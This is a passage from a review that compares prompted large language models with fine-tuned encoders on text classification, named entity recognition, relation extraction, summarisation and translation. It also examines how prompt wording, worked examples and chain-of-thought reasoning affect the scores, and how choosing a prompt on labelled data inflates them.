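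Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that serves as a second test, although they did not design it as one. Besides prompting the LLMs, they fed them each text, took the vector of numbers from a layer about three quarters of the way through the network, and trained a small classifier on those vectors with the dataset's labels. The LLM's weights stayed the same, so any gain over prompting comes from using the labels to decide which texts belong to which class.

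| Task | Prompted LLM | Small classifier on the LLM's vectors | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 65.9 | 82.1 | 16.2 |
| Disguised with emoji | 61.5 | 78.5 | 17.0 |
| Disguised with similar sounds | 59.3 | 76.4 | 17.1 |
| Legal text in source code | 81.7 | 92.4 | 10.7 |
| Malicious code | 96.3 | 99.7 | 3.4 |
| True and false statements | 86.2 | 90.0 | 3.8 |

As the explanation predicts, the labels helped most with hate speech, where people disagree about what counts, and least with truth and malicious code, where the category hardly depends on who is annotating. But on hate speech the encoders still scored 6 to 8 points higher than the classifier that used the LLM's vectors, so conventions don't explain the whole gap. The LLMs may represent the disguised wording poorly, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or retraining all of a model's weights may work better than training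 a classifier on vectors from a fixed model.

When classifying attack types in the terrorism data, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95 on bombings, about the same as both encoders, because words such as "explosion" and "detonated" identify them. On the class "Unknown" it scored 7, while ConfliBERT scored 65 and ModernBERT 61. The other two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, scored 3 and 9. The prompt instructed all three to use "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions, but it couldn't convey how vague a report had to be for the database's coders to use that label. Excluding this class cuts ConfliBERT's macro-F1 lead over Gemini from 10.6 points to 4.4.

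Meher describes the LLM test as zero-shot, but the prompt in the paper's appendix contains five worked examples, none of which illustrates "Unknown". If the models received these examples, their scores on the other eight classes may be partly due to them.

Human judges give a rougher estimate of how much the annotation conventions matter. Zhang, Deng and colleagues had people check 150 of the LLMs' structured sentiment answers. Judges who had studied the original annotation rules accepted 78, and judges who had seen only the prompt accepted 91. So 13 of the 72 answers rejected under the annotation rules were acceptable going by the prompt alone, and the other 59 were wrong by either standard. These tasks were harder than choosing one label and the models were those of 2023, but the result suggests that conventions don't explain every lost point.

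The topic results from the South Slavic study don't support Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' explanation that the encoders succeeded on topics because they were fine-tuned on labels that follow specific guidelines. No human labelled the training data for either topic encoder. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, labelled the 30,000 parliamentary speeches, and an LLM also labelled the 15,000 news articles. Those encoders learned an LLM's interpretation of the label descriptions, so their lead over the weaker LLMs mostly reflects the quality of the LLM that labelled their training data. Only the genre encoder, trained on 1,772 hand-labelled texts, learned human conventions, and its clearest wins came on the easier test sets.

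### Is it the labels or the encoder?

These studies mostly compare a fine-tuned encoder with an LLM that has not been fine-tuned, so an encoder's better results could come from its design as well as its training. An encoder reads the words on both sides of each token, while a GPT-style LLM reads only the words before it. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the encoders' success with disguised hate speech to this difference.

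Fine-tuned LLMs help to separate the two causes. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters outperformed RoBERTa-large when both were fine-tuned. On the terrorism data, the encoders did better. ConflLlama, a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, classified 72.9% of incidents correctly, compared with 75.8% for ModernBERT and 79.7% for ConfliBERT. It was still 7 points ahead of the best prompted LLM, Gemini 3 Flash.

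In both cases the trained model beat the untrained model of the same kind. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, prompted on the same incidents, scored 31.3%. Training on the labels accounts for most of the difference, and whether an encoder or a large fine-tuned LLM scores higher depends on the LLM's size and the task. An encoder needs far less computation, which is enough reason for many users to prefer it when the scores are close.

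### Classifying by label descriptions alone

Users with no labelled data have alternatives to a general LLM. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 English datasets covering sentiment, topic, emotion and intent (what a user wants an assistant to do). Each dataset has between 2 and 77 labels. The models received no labelled examples from any of the datasets, so they had to match texts to labels by the meaning of the words.

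Qwen3-Reranker-8B had the highest macro-F1, 72. Search systems use rerankers to score how relevant a document is to a query, and here the text served as the query and each label's description as a document. General LLMs with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached at most 67. Their prompts listed the labels as multiple-choice options, and the program took the most probable option, so answers outside the list could not lower their scores. These LLMs did particularly well on topics. Most LLMs did worse than encoders on topics in the South Slavic study, but those encoders had been trained for the task, so the two results don't conflict.

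The older way to classify without task labels uses a model trained on inference data to rate how strongly the text supports each label, treated as a statement. Aarab found that such models stopped improving as they grew larger. Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend one of them, BART-MNLI, as a practical choice for misinformation replies when there is no training data. With the generic labels, its macro-F1 was 33, which is what random guessing would score on three equally common classes. The specific labels raised it to 54 on the water claim, but the scores on the other two claims were only 34 and 27.

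*BTZSC* includes no encoder fine-tuned on the 22 tasks, so the score of 72 can't be compared with what a model trained on labelled data would have achieved. Its largest general LLM has 12 billion parameters, and the South Slavic results suggest that much stronger LLMs would score higher.

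## What happens when the answer must be extracted or written?

In extraction tasks, the model must pick out phrases from a text, such as the names in a news story. In generation tasks, it must write new text, such as a summary or a translation. ChatGPT scored far below fine-tuned systems on both in 2023. In extraction, it missed names, wrongly added others and misjudged where names began or ended. The summarisation results are harder to interpret, because people often preferred the summary that scored lower.

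### One sentence, tagged and generated

Named entity recognition (NER) is the standard extraction task. A fine-tuned encoder treats it as sequence labelling, choosing a tag for every word. Its output layer produces one set of probabilities per word, whereas a film review classifier produces one set for the whole review. B marks the first word of a name, I a later word of the same name, and O a word outside any name. If the annotators mark organisations and people and leave articles out of names, the tags for "The European Court heard Maria Lang of Siemens" are O B I O B I O B.

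| Word | The | European | Court | heard | Maria | Lang | of | Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | O | B-ORG | I-ORG | O | B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG |

A prompted LLM writes the names out instead. Its answer might list "The European Court" and "Siemens" as organisations and "Maria Lang" as a person. Most readers would accept that answer, but the usual scoring rule counts a name only if its type and both its boundaries match the annotation. "The European Court" therefore counts as a wrong name, and "European Court" as a missed one. That leaves two correct names out of three predicted and three annotated:

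F1 = 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 67%

An encoder can make the same mistake, but it learns from its training data where this dataset's names begin. It also can't return a name that isn't in the sentence, because it only tags words already there. An LLM can correct a spelling, or list a name only once when it appears twice.

A model's score on an extraction task can depend heavily on the output format. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open LLMs of 3 to 9 billion parameters on CoNLL03, a collection of news stories in which annotators marked people, places, organisations and "miscellaneous" names. The models averaged 93.6 in F1 when they copied out the sentence with brackets around the names. They averaged 61.6 when they had to give the character positions where each name starts and ends (4 and 18 for "European Court"), because they could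 not reliably count characters.

*Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), a study of Luxembourgish, reports a more extreme failure. GPT-5 returned only O tags, as if the texts contained no names, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison without investigating why. The format is a likely cause, since GPT-5 extracts names fairly well in other tests.

### ChatGPT's extraction scores in 2023

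On CoNLL03, Qin and colleagues measured an F1 of 53.2 for zero-shot ChatGPT, against 94.6 for the best fine-tuned system. The scores for each class show which classes account for the gap. They appear here next to those of Flair, a trained tagger from 2018.

| Class | ChatGPT | Flair |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 87.2 | 97.4 |
| Location | 66.7 | 94.0 |
| Organisation | 51.4 | 91.9 |
| Miscellaneous | 4.1 | 83.0 |
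| All | 53.2 | 93.0 |

ChatGPT did well on the class with the most self-explanatory name but almost completely failed on "miscellaneous", whose name doesn't explain what belongs in it. In one printed error, it listed "Bowling" as a miscellaneous name where the annotators had marked no name. This is an extreme case of the problem of annotation conventions. Asking for one type of name at a time lowered the F1 of the related model GPT-3.5 from 53.5 to 34.8.

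ChatGPT's limitations explain only part of the 41-point gap. In *DE-NER* (2026), GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 70.6 on the same dataset with a plain prompt, 17 points more than in Qin's test, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75.5. GPT-3.5-Turbo was again best on people (91.2) and worst on miscellaneous names (21.2). GPT-4o-mini's score is still 19 points below that of the best fine-tuned system.

Laskar and colleagues tested ChatGPT on WNUT 17, a set of social media posts with unusual names, and measured an F1 of 27.0. ChatGPT found 56.2% of the names the annotators had marked (recall), but only 18.0% of the names it listed counted as correct under the dataset's rules (precision). It therefore listed about three times as many names as the annotators had marked.

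### Names in German and in international law

Newer studies show a smaller gap on some datasets and a wide one on others. In *NER-D*, Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026) compiled 13 German datasets, from parliamentary debates to archaeology, and compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored every answer by exact match, which requires the same string as the annotation, and by partial match, which also accepts near misses such as an extra article. The table shows averages over the 12 datasets that have training data, with Qwen 3.5 9B representing the open models.

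| Model | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no examples | 50.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, no examples | 48.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, five examples in the prompt | 54.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 74.7 | 81.3 |

The fine-tuned model leads GPT-5.4 mini by 24.3 points on exact match and 15.5 on partial match, so over a third of the gap comes from near misses. The other 15.5 points come from missed names, extra names and wrong types. In a set of German court decisions with 16 types of name, some close in meaning, the models that had not been fine-tuned tended to label each name with several types. They had high recall but low precision, as ChatGPT did on WNUT 17.

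NER-D compares trained LLMs with untrained ones and includes no encoder. Zhan and colleagues compared LLMs with an encoder on CoNLL03. Their best fine-tuned LLM, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.9, compared with 91.7 for a fine-tuned BERT and 93.6 for the best older system. On GENIA, a set of molecular biology abstracts in which one name can contain another, the best LLM scored four points below the best encoder-based system. As in classification, training on labels matters much more than the choice between an encoder and a small fine-tuned LLM.

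But GPT-5.4 mini is a cheaper model, and stronger LLMs have come closer to fine-tuned encoders. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,987 sentences from international court decisions and UN Security Council resolutions, with seven types of legal reference. The overall score is micro-F1, which pools the counts for all types, so common types weigh more than rare ones. "Soft law", one of the two rarest types, means non-binding instruments such as declarations.

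| System | Labelled examples | Micro-F1 | F1 on soft law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 82.7 | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 79.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5, in the prompt | 87.3 | 70.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned encoder | 2,110 sentences | 84.9 | 42.3 |

Zero-shot GPT-5.5 was two points behind the encoder. Claude Opus 4.6 was two points ahead when given five examples, which the researchers picked to illustrate difficult distinctions. The encoder had the best score (94.1) on numbered provisions such as "Article 2, paragraph 4", which follow a regular pattern and make up over a third of the data. It did poorly on soft law, for which it had only 140 training examples.

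Two features of this study favour the LLMs. Every prompt contained a full glossary of the seven types, far more help than ChatGPT got from the words "miscellaneous entity". More seriously, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the dataset's annotations. A human annotator reviewed them, but 89.6% of the final references are identical to Claude's drafts. Where two boundaries were equally defensible, the annotator probably kept Claude's choice. The bias can't be overwhelming, since zero-shot Claude scored below GPT-5.5, but it could easily account for a two-point lead.

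### Biomedical names and relations

Biomedical text has the longest run of comparable results because Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, repeated an earlier set of tests on newer models. The GPT-4 and fine-tuned model scores below come from the earlier study, *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*. The first two rows show named entity recognition (NER). The third shows relation extraction, the task of finding how two entities are connected, in this case whether and how one drug affects another.

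| Task | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-5, five examples | Best fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (BC5CDR) | 79.9 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 95.0 |
| Diseases (NCBI Disease) | 58.3 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 90.9 |
| Drug interactions (DDI2013) | 29.7 | 32.8 | 78.6 | 79.2 |

GPT-5 halved the gap on chemicals but was still 22 points behind on diseases. Disease names are harder to delimit because annotators must decide whether words such as "hereditary" or "early-onset" belong to the name. In the earlier tests, no prompted LLM got more than 512 of the 960 disease names exactly right, while a fine-tuned BioBERT got 863. Fine-tuning helped LLMs on diseases too, raising the score of LLaMA 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, from 22.1 with no examples to 86.8.

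In the drug interaction row, GPT-5 appears to have caught up with the fine-tuned encoder, but so does the older GPT-4o, with 78.7. A 46-point jump from GPT-4 to GPT-4o on the same prompts and test data would be extraordinary, and Hou and colleagues don't explain it. A difference in scoring could produce it, for example if the newer results gave more weight to the many drug pairs that don't interact. Until someone rescores all the models the same way, this row is weak evidence that LLMs have closed the gap in relation extraction.

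Relation extraction is still difficult for both small and large models without task-specific training. *GLiNER-Relex* (2026) compared an encoder-based model, which receives the names of the possible relations along with the text, with GPT-5-mini on four datasets. Neither model was trained on these datasets. GPT-5-mini scored higher on CoNLL04 (42.4 against 40.4) and on FewRel, which has 100 types of relation (15.0 against 12.5). The encoder-based model had the higher average over all four, 25.6 against 22.1. Its lead came entirely from the other two datasets, where the averages work out to about 25 against 15. With scores this low, either model would be a poor choice for filling a database without human review.

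### What ROUGE rewards

A text can have many good summaries, whereas an extraction task has a right answer, even if its boundaries are debatable. Researchers usually score a summary by comparing it with a single human-written reference, and the standard measure is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 is an F1 score over the words that the two summaries share, ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

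Suppose the reference is "Anna will bring cake to the party on Friday". One system writes "Anna will bring cake to the party on Monday", and another writes "Anna promised a cake for the Friday party". The first shares eight of its nine words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 8 / (9 + 9), or 89%. The second shares five of its eight words, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 5 / (9 + 8), or 59%.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
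|---|---|---|---|
| "... to the party on Monday" (wrong day) | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| "Anna promised a cake for the Friday party" (right) | 59 | 0 | 47 |

The false summary scores best on all three measures because it resembles the reference. Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce this resemblance, because the test references come from the same source as the training summaries and share their length, phrasing and choice of facts.

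On SAMSum, a set of short chat conversations with one-line summaries, ChatGPT's ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores averaged 31.0 in Qin's test, compared with 40.5 for the best fine-tuned system. ChatGPT's summaries averaged 36.6 words and the references 20.0, and this difference in length alone limits the score. A 36.6-word summary that contained every word of a 20-word reference would have a ROUGE-1 of only 2 × 20 / (20 + 36.6) = 0.71, or 71 on a 100-point scale.

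Qin and colleagues therefore suspected that the summaries scored low because they were too long, and asked ChatGPT for no more than 25 words. The average length fell to 22.8 words, which raises the highest possible ROUGE-1 score to about 93, but the average ROUGE score fell from 31.0 to 30.6. They concluded that the length limit may have harmed the summaries. Or the shorter summaries may have been just as good but used different words from the references. Either way, excess length was not the main reason for the low score.

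In a similar experiment, however, Laskar and colleagues found that word limits clearly improved ChatGPT's ROUGE scores on three datasets, including SAMSum, and failed to help only on CNN/DM, a set of news articles. ChatGPT exceeded the limit in 73.5% of its answers overall. The two groups used different prompts, which may explain why their SAMSum results disagree.

### When people judge the summaries

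Laskar and colleagues also had people compare ChatGPT's summaries with those of SummaReranker, a fine-tuned system with much higher ROUGE scores. Two annotators read 50 articles from CNN/DM and 50 from XSum, a news dataset with one-sentence summaries. The summaries appeared in random order, and the annotators did not know which system had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's summary in 78% of the CNN/DM cases and 92% of the XSum cases. With 50 articles, the margin of error on the 78% figure is about 12 points, so chance doesn't explain the preference.

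The experiment has weaknesses that favour ChatGPT. The paper's authors judged the summaries themselves. ChatGPT's summaries also tended to be long, and a reader asked to reward informativeness may prefer a longer summary to a single sentence. A user who needs one-line summaries might choose differently.

In the biomedical benchmark, two healthcare professionals rated summaries of 50 research articles from 1 to 5, scoring separate qualities rather than giving a single overall preference. The fine-tuned system was BART, a pretrained text-to-text model far smaller than GPT-4.

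| System | ROUGE-L | Accuracy | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 43.2 | 4.76 | 4.02 | 4.05 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 24.2 | 4.83 | 3.57 | 4.73 |

GPT-4's ROUGE-L score was 44% lower than BART's. The professionals found the two about equally accurate. They judged GPT-4 more readable in 34 of the 50 cases and less readable in one, but less complete in 22 and more complete in nine. The low ROUGE-L score therefore partly reflected a real fault, since GPT-4 left out things that a specialist wanted, but it greatly overstated that fault and did not capture GPT-4's better readability.

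ROUGE scores have not improved much since then. GPT-5's ROUGE-L on biomedical summaries is about 21, no better than GPT-4's, although GPT-5 is far better at answering medical questions. Hou and colleagues attribute the low score to summaries that stay conceptual and omit the evidence.

They also report that GPT-5 did far worse than GPT-4 at rewriting scientific abstracts in plain language, with a ROUGE-L of 22.1 against 48.6, and attribute the gap to its wordiness. The GPT-4 figure looks like a copying error, because the benchmark they took it from lists 24.1 for GPT-4 on that dataset and 48.6 as its average over all 12 datasets. The real drop is about two points, which is weak evidence about either model's writing.

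### Translation

In 2023, Laskar and colleagues scored ChatGPT's translations with an automatic word-overlap measure on test sets from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). ChatGPT beat the best fine-tuned systems at translating between German and French, but not on the other language pairs, all of which included English. It was particularly weak on languages with little text online, such as Kazakh. It did better than PaLM when translating out of English but worse when translating into it.

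LLMs soon became regular competitors in the WMT contest. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) has the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* covers a contest open to systems for 30 language pairs, and in its subtitle Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) call for an end to evaluation on easy test sets. If a test is too easy, a dedicated translation model and a general LLM can both score near the top, and the results then don't show which is better.

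Automatic scores create a second problem, similar to the one with ROUGE. The WMT25 organisers based their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) on automatic scores alone, and warned that it may favour systems that re-rank their output. Such a system produces many candidate translations and submits the one that a quality-scoring program rates highest. If the contest then scores entries with a similar program, the system has already optimised for that score. The official ranking relies on human evaluation, which the organisers consider more reliable.

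LLM systems now use selection of this kind as well. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for all 23 translation directions of the 2026 contest. An LLM, prompted to refine its work, writes a series of candidate translations. Other LLM calls then compare the candidates in pairs, and the system submits the one with the most wins. On the 2025 test data, these pairwise votes chose better translations than scoring each candidate separately.

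An entry like this involves much more than a single zero-shot prompt, so an ordinary user could not infer from its rank what to expect from a chatbot. Dedicated models are also still being developed. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from November, presents a new series of multilingual translation models. A fair comparison between the two kinds of system needs human judges and equal effort on both.

WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously bad outliers, instead of using automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge. The organisers were also considering tests of internet slang and drawn-out spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu", formal and informal address, glossaries that a translation must follow, and documents in formats such as JSON and HTML that must still work after translation. General LLMs are trained extensively to follow instructions like these, while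 a model trained only on pairs of sentences and their translations is not.

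## How much does the prompt change the result?

An LLM's score depends on the prompt as well as the model, whereas a fine-tuned encoder needs no prompt. In early 2023, adding worked examples with reasoning to ChatGPT's prompts raised its average on GLUE from 78.7 to 86.2, nearly matching the best encoder in that test. On Polish reviews, scores for the best and worst of three phrasings differed by 20 points. Most prompt changes have much smaller effects. Asking for reasoning adds about one point on average in classification, and some of the largest differences come from prompts that leave out part of the task.

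### What a prompt can vary

Suppose a shop wants an LLM to sort reviews such as "Delivery took three weeks, but the shoes are lovely" into positive, negative, neutral and mixed. Whoever writes the prompt makes six choices:

- Wording. "What is the sentiment?" and "Is this customer happy?" may get different answers for this review.
- Label names and definitions. A line saying whether complaints about delivery count would settle the case. More specific labels had helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the misinformation test by Lee and colleagues.
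- Order of the options. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, cite tests in which reordering the options or renaming the labels changed scores significantly.
- Output format. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), some open LLMs added explanations to as many as 10% of their answers, even though a program controlled the output structure. The researchers counted these answers as errors.
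- Worked examples. Their number, content and order can all matter. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes an earlier study in which reordering the examples caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often didn't suit another.
- Reasoning. The prompt can ask for the label straight away or for written reasoning first, which is chain-of-thought prompting.

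*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) also lists label priors, meaning a model's preference for one label before it has read the text. Suppose a model gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30% when the review in the prompt is empty, and 60% and 40% for a real review. Its answer is "positive", but the review moved it towards "negative". Calibration divides each probability by its empty-review value, which gives 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 for positive and 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 for negative, so the answer becomes "negative". Rewording the prompt can change the prior, and so change the answer for borderline texts, even when the question stays the same.

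### Examples and reasoning on GLUE

Zhong and colleagues tested five additions to their one-sentence prompts on the same small GLUE samples. Two prompts included solved examples from the training data, either one or five. A third included no examples but told ChatGPT to answer step by step. The last two included one or five examples with the reasoning written out.

| Prompt | GLUE average | Paraphrase (MRPC, 50 items) | Inference (MNLI matched, 75 items) | RTE, 50 items | RTE, all 277 items |
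|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 78.7 | 66.0 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| One example | 78.5 | 66.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Five examples | 83.8 | 76.0 | 82.7 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| "Step by step", no examples | 83.7 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 85.9 |
| One example with reasoning | 84.3 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 92.0 | 87.0 |
| Five examples with reasoning | 86.2 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 92.0 | 89.9 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | Not reported |

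When the prompt included five examples with reasoning, ChatGPT's average score rose above those of BERT-large (85.4) and RoBERTa-base (84.7) and came within 1.6 points of RoBERTa-large's. The samples were too small to reliably rank models whose averages are this close. There is stronger evidence that the examples improved ChatGPT's own results, because on the full RTE set it answered 249 questions correctly with them and 232 with the plain instruction.

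The paraphrase score rose by 16 points, probably because writing out a comparison helped ChatGPT detect differences it had previously missed. But on matched MNLI, where plain ChatGPT had narrowly led the encoders, every addition lowered its score.

Adding a single example to the prompt helped little on average and lowered scores on several tasks. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the grammar task with five different examples, one at a time, the score varied, and it was higher when the example resembled the test sentences.

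Reasoned examples also take work. The group had ChatGPT draft the reasoning and then edited it by hand. One of their printed examples for the grammar task correctly labels "Surprised me that you came early" as ungrammatical, but for the false reason that it contains no verb. ChatGPT's grammar score still rose from 56.0 to 68.2 with five reasoned examples, three points above RoBERTa-large.

### Rewriting the prompt

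Kocoń and colleagues rewrote their prompts for four tasks, drawing on published patterns such as giving the model a role or framing the task as a game. The largest gain was 14.8 points, on the Polish reviews in PolEmo, but the 14 rewritten prompts averaged 2.9 points below the originals.

| Task | Original prompt | Rewritten prompts, lowest to highest | Mean of rewritten prompts | Specialised system |
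|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 88.1 | 75.1 to 81.2 (four prompts) | 77.9 | 92.1 |
| Pronoun inference (WNLI) | 81.7 | 74.2 to 77.5 (three) | 75.9 | 97.9 |
| GoEmotions | 25.6 | 21.8 to 26.4 (four) | 24.1 | 52.8 |
| PolEmo | 44.1 | 38.6 to 58.9 (three) | 51.8 | 76.4 |

All seven rewrites for the two inference tasks did worse than the originals. The wording may not be the reason, because the group ran the originals through the chatbot's website and the rewrites through OpenAI's official interface, so the model version or its settings may have changed too. The group had also picked the originals for doing well on a validation sample, which favored them in the comparison.

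Comparing the prompt rewrites with each other avoids both problems. Their scores differ by 6 points on RTE, 5 on GoEmotions, 20 on PolEmo and 3 on WNLI, where 3 points is two or three of the 71 questions.

The three PolEmo prompts offered the same four labels and described the task in nearly the same words. The lowest-scoring prompt asked for the answer as a Python list. The second gave ChatGPT the role of an assistant that can judge sentiment, asked for a single lowercase word, and scored 19.2 points higher. The third added that the annotators were qualified sociologists and linguists from Poland, and scored another 1.1 points higher. Nearly all of the improvement came with the change in role and output format, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

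A careful writer could not have predicted how the prompts would rank on RTE either. The prompt closest to the dataset's own definition, which asked whether a fact in the second text was correct given the first, scored lowest. The best prompt asked whether the two texts were "logically connected", which is vaguer and, taken literally, would include contradictions.

ChatGPT did not match the specialised system with any of the 14 prompts. The best PolEmo prompt reduced ChatGPT's relative loss from 42% to 23%, which would lower a user's estimate of what labelling data is worth.

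### How much of the sensitivity comes from incomplete prompts

Pecher and colleagues suspected that many studies had exaggerated how much results depend on the prompt by using prompts that barely state the task. For each of seven datasets, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave an instruction and listed the possible answers. They ran both sets on five open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning.

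On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3 points across the full instructions. When the models had to write their answers as text, the minimal prompts often did no better than chance, because a model given only a film review may continue the review.

Researchers often get around stray text by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the label words. Pecher and colleagues found that this can hide the problem. With minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave the label words probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. Other text was far more likely, and the recorded answer was whichever label word was slightly less improbable.

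Full instructions did not always help. On AG News, a set of news stories in four topics, they did worse than the minimal prompts for every model. Adding two worked examples per class improved accuracy and stability most consistently. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that other work also found large effects with prompts that do state the task. The most quoted figure is in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, which cites an experiment where formatting alone changed performance by up to 76 points. That is the largest difference found across a set of tasks, not a typical one.

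Worked examples were also the most useful addition in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), where LLMs sorted Germans' written reasons for taking part in a survey. For both open models, examples raised macro-F1 by 0.18 over a bare instruction. Describing the categories helped less and made results worse for some of them. A fine-tuned GPT model reached 0.87, 0.16 higher than the same model with examples in the prompt.

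### When reasoning helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons between them. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. For everything else, the average was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern.

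Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used an LLM to extract results from 1,737 papers on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The average gain from reasoning was 14.6 points in mathematics, 1.0 in text classification and 0.8 in inference. The last two gains were not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.45 and 0.21). This second review is not fully independent of the first, because it covers the same period and probably includes many of the same papers. Two doctoral students checked 40 of the extracted records and found the prompting method right in 86% of them.

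Park and colleagues also found that the median gain from reasoning was 0.9 points when the prompt contained examples and 1.3 when it didn't, so examples don't make reasoning more valuable. Among the comparisons where examples lowered the score, 14% involved emotion or sentiment and 13% involved structured output such as named entities. These shares depend on how often researchers tested each kind of task, so they don't show that examples lower scores more often on emotion or structured-output tasks.

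An average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) gave nine LLMs the same zero-shot prompt with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step". The table shows macro-F1 for five of the models, with the direct-answer score first.

| Model | News topics | Irony in tweets | Sarcasm in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9, 86.7 | 85.9, 86.0 | 75.0, 75.3 |
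| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5, 84.4 | 71.5, 76.4 | 53.7, 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3, 84.7 | 79.3, 74.8 | 67.0, 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 80.9, 81.5 | 70.2, 62.0 | 62.1, 52.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 78.3, 83.9 | 44.0, 66.1 | 32.0, 53.0 |

The paper's summary reports a typical gain of 1% to 3% for big models, but the average gain for the five big models across all five datasets is about half a point.

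Qwen3's jump on sarcasm seems to come from correcting a bias toward one label. Its direct answers were right only 32% of the time on a two-way choice, worse than chance, so it was probably labeling far too many tweets sarcastic. Llama's direct answers were reasonably balanced between the two labels, but they became unbalanced when it reasoned. For irony and sarcasm, then, whether to ask for reasoning depends at least as much on the model as on the task.

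Longer reasoning helped some of the larger models more. It raised GPT-5.2's score on sarcasm from 75.0 to 79.4, and the score of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, on irony from 71.6 to 80.1. Elaborate search strategies often lowered scores. One that explores a tree of partial arguments cut GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0. The scores for these strategies need some caution, because the paper describes five randomly sampled runs for each setting but lists a spread of 0.00 for many of them, so those entries probably come from single runs.

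### Choosing a prompt uses labels

When prompts differ this much, researchers can write several, score them on labelled texts and keep the best. The test is then no longer zero-shot for someone with no labelled data, because choosing the prompt required labels even though the model saw none. Kocoń and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both selected prompts this way. In a fair comparison, the fine-tuned model could train on the same labels.

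Choosing on the test set itself is worse, because it also inflates the score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher scores each one on 50 different texts. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

and the highest of ten such scores lies about 1.54 standard errors above the truth on average. The winning prompt therefore appears to score about 89%, although it is no better than the others. With 1,000 texts per prompt it would appear to score 82%. Researchers normally test all their prompts on the same texts, where the prompts share many mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller.

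To prevent this, *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research practicum, tells readers to finalize the list of labels and the scoring rules, including rules for malformed answers, before writing any prompts. It also tells them to take worked examples only from the training data and to keep other settings constant while varying the prompt.

The remaining step is to run several prompts and report all the results. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) used two collections of tasks. For the collection with many prompts per task, it reports the average and spread of the scores. The other had only one prompt per task, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a poor prompt. Reported as an average and range, ChatGPT's PolEmo score would be 51.8 (38.6 to 58.9).

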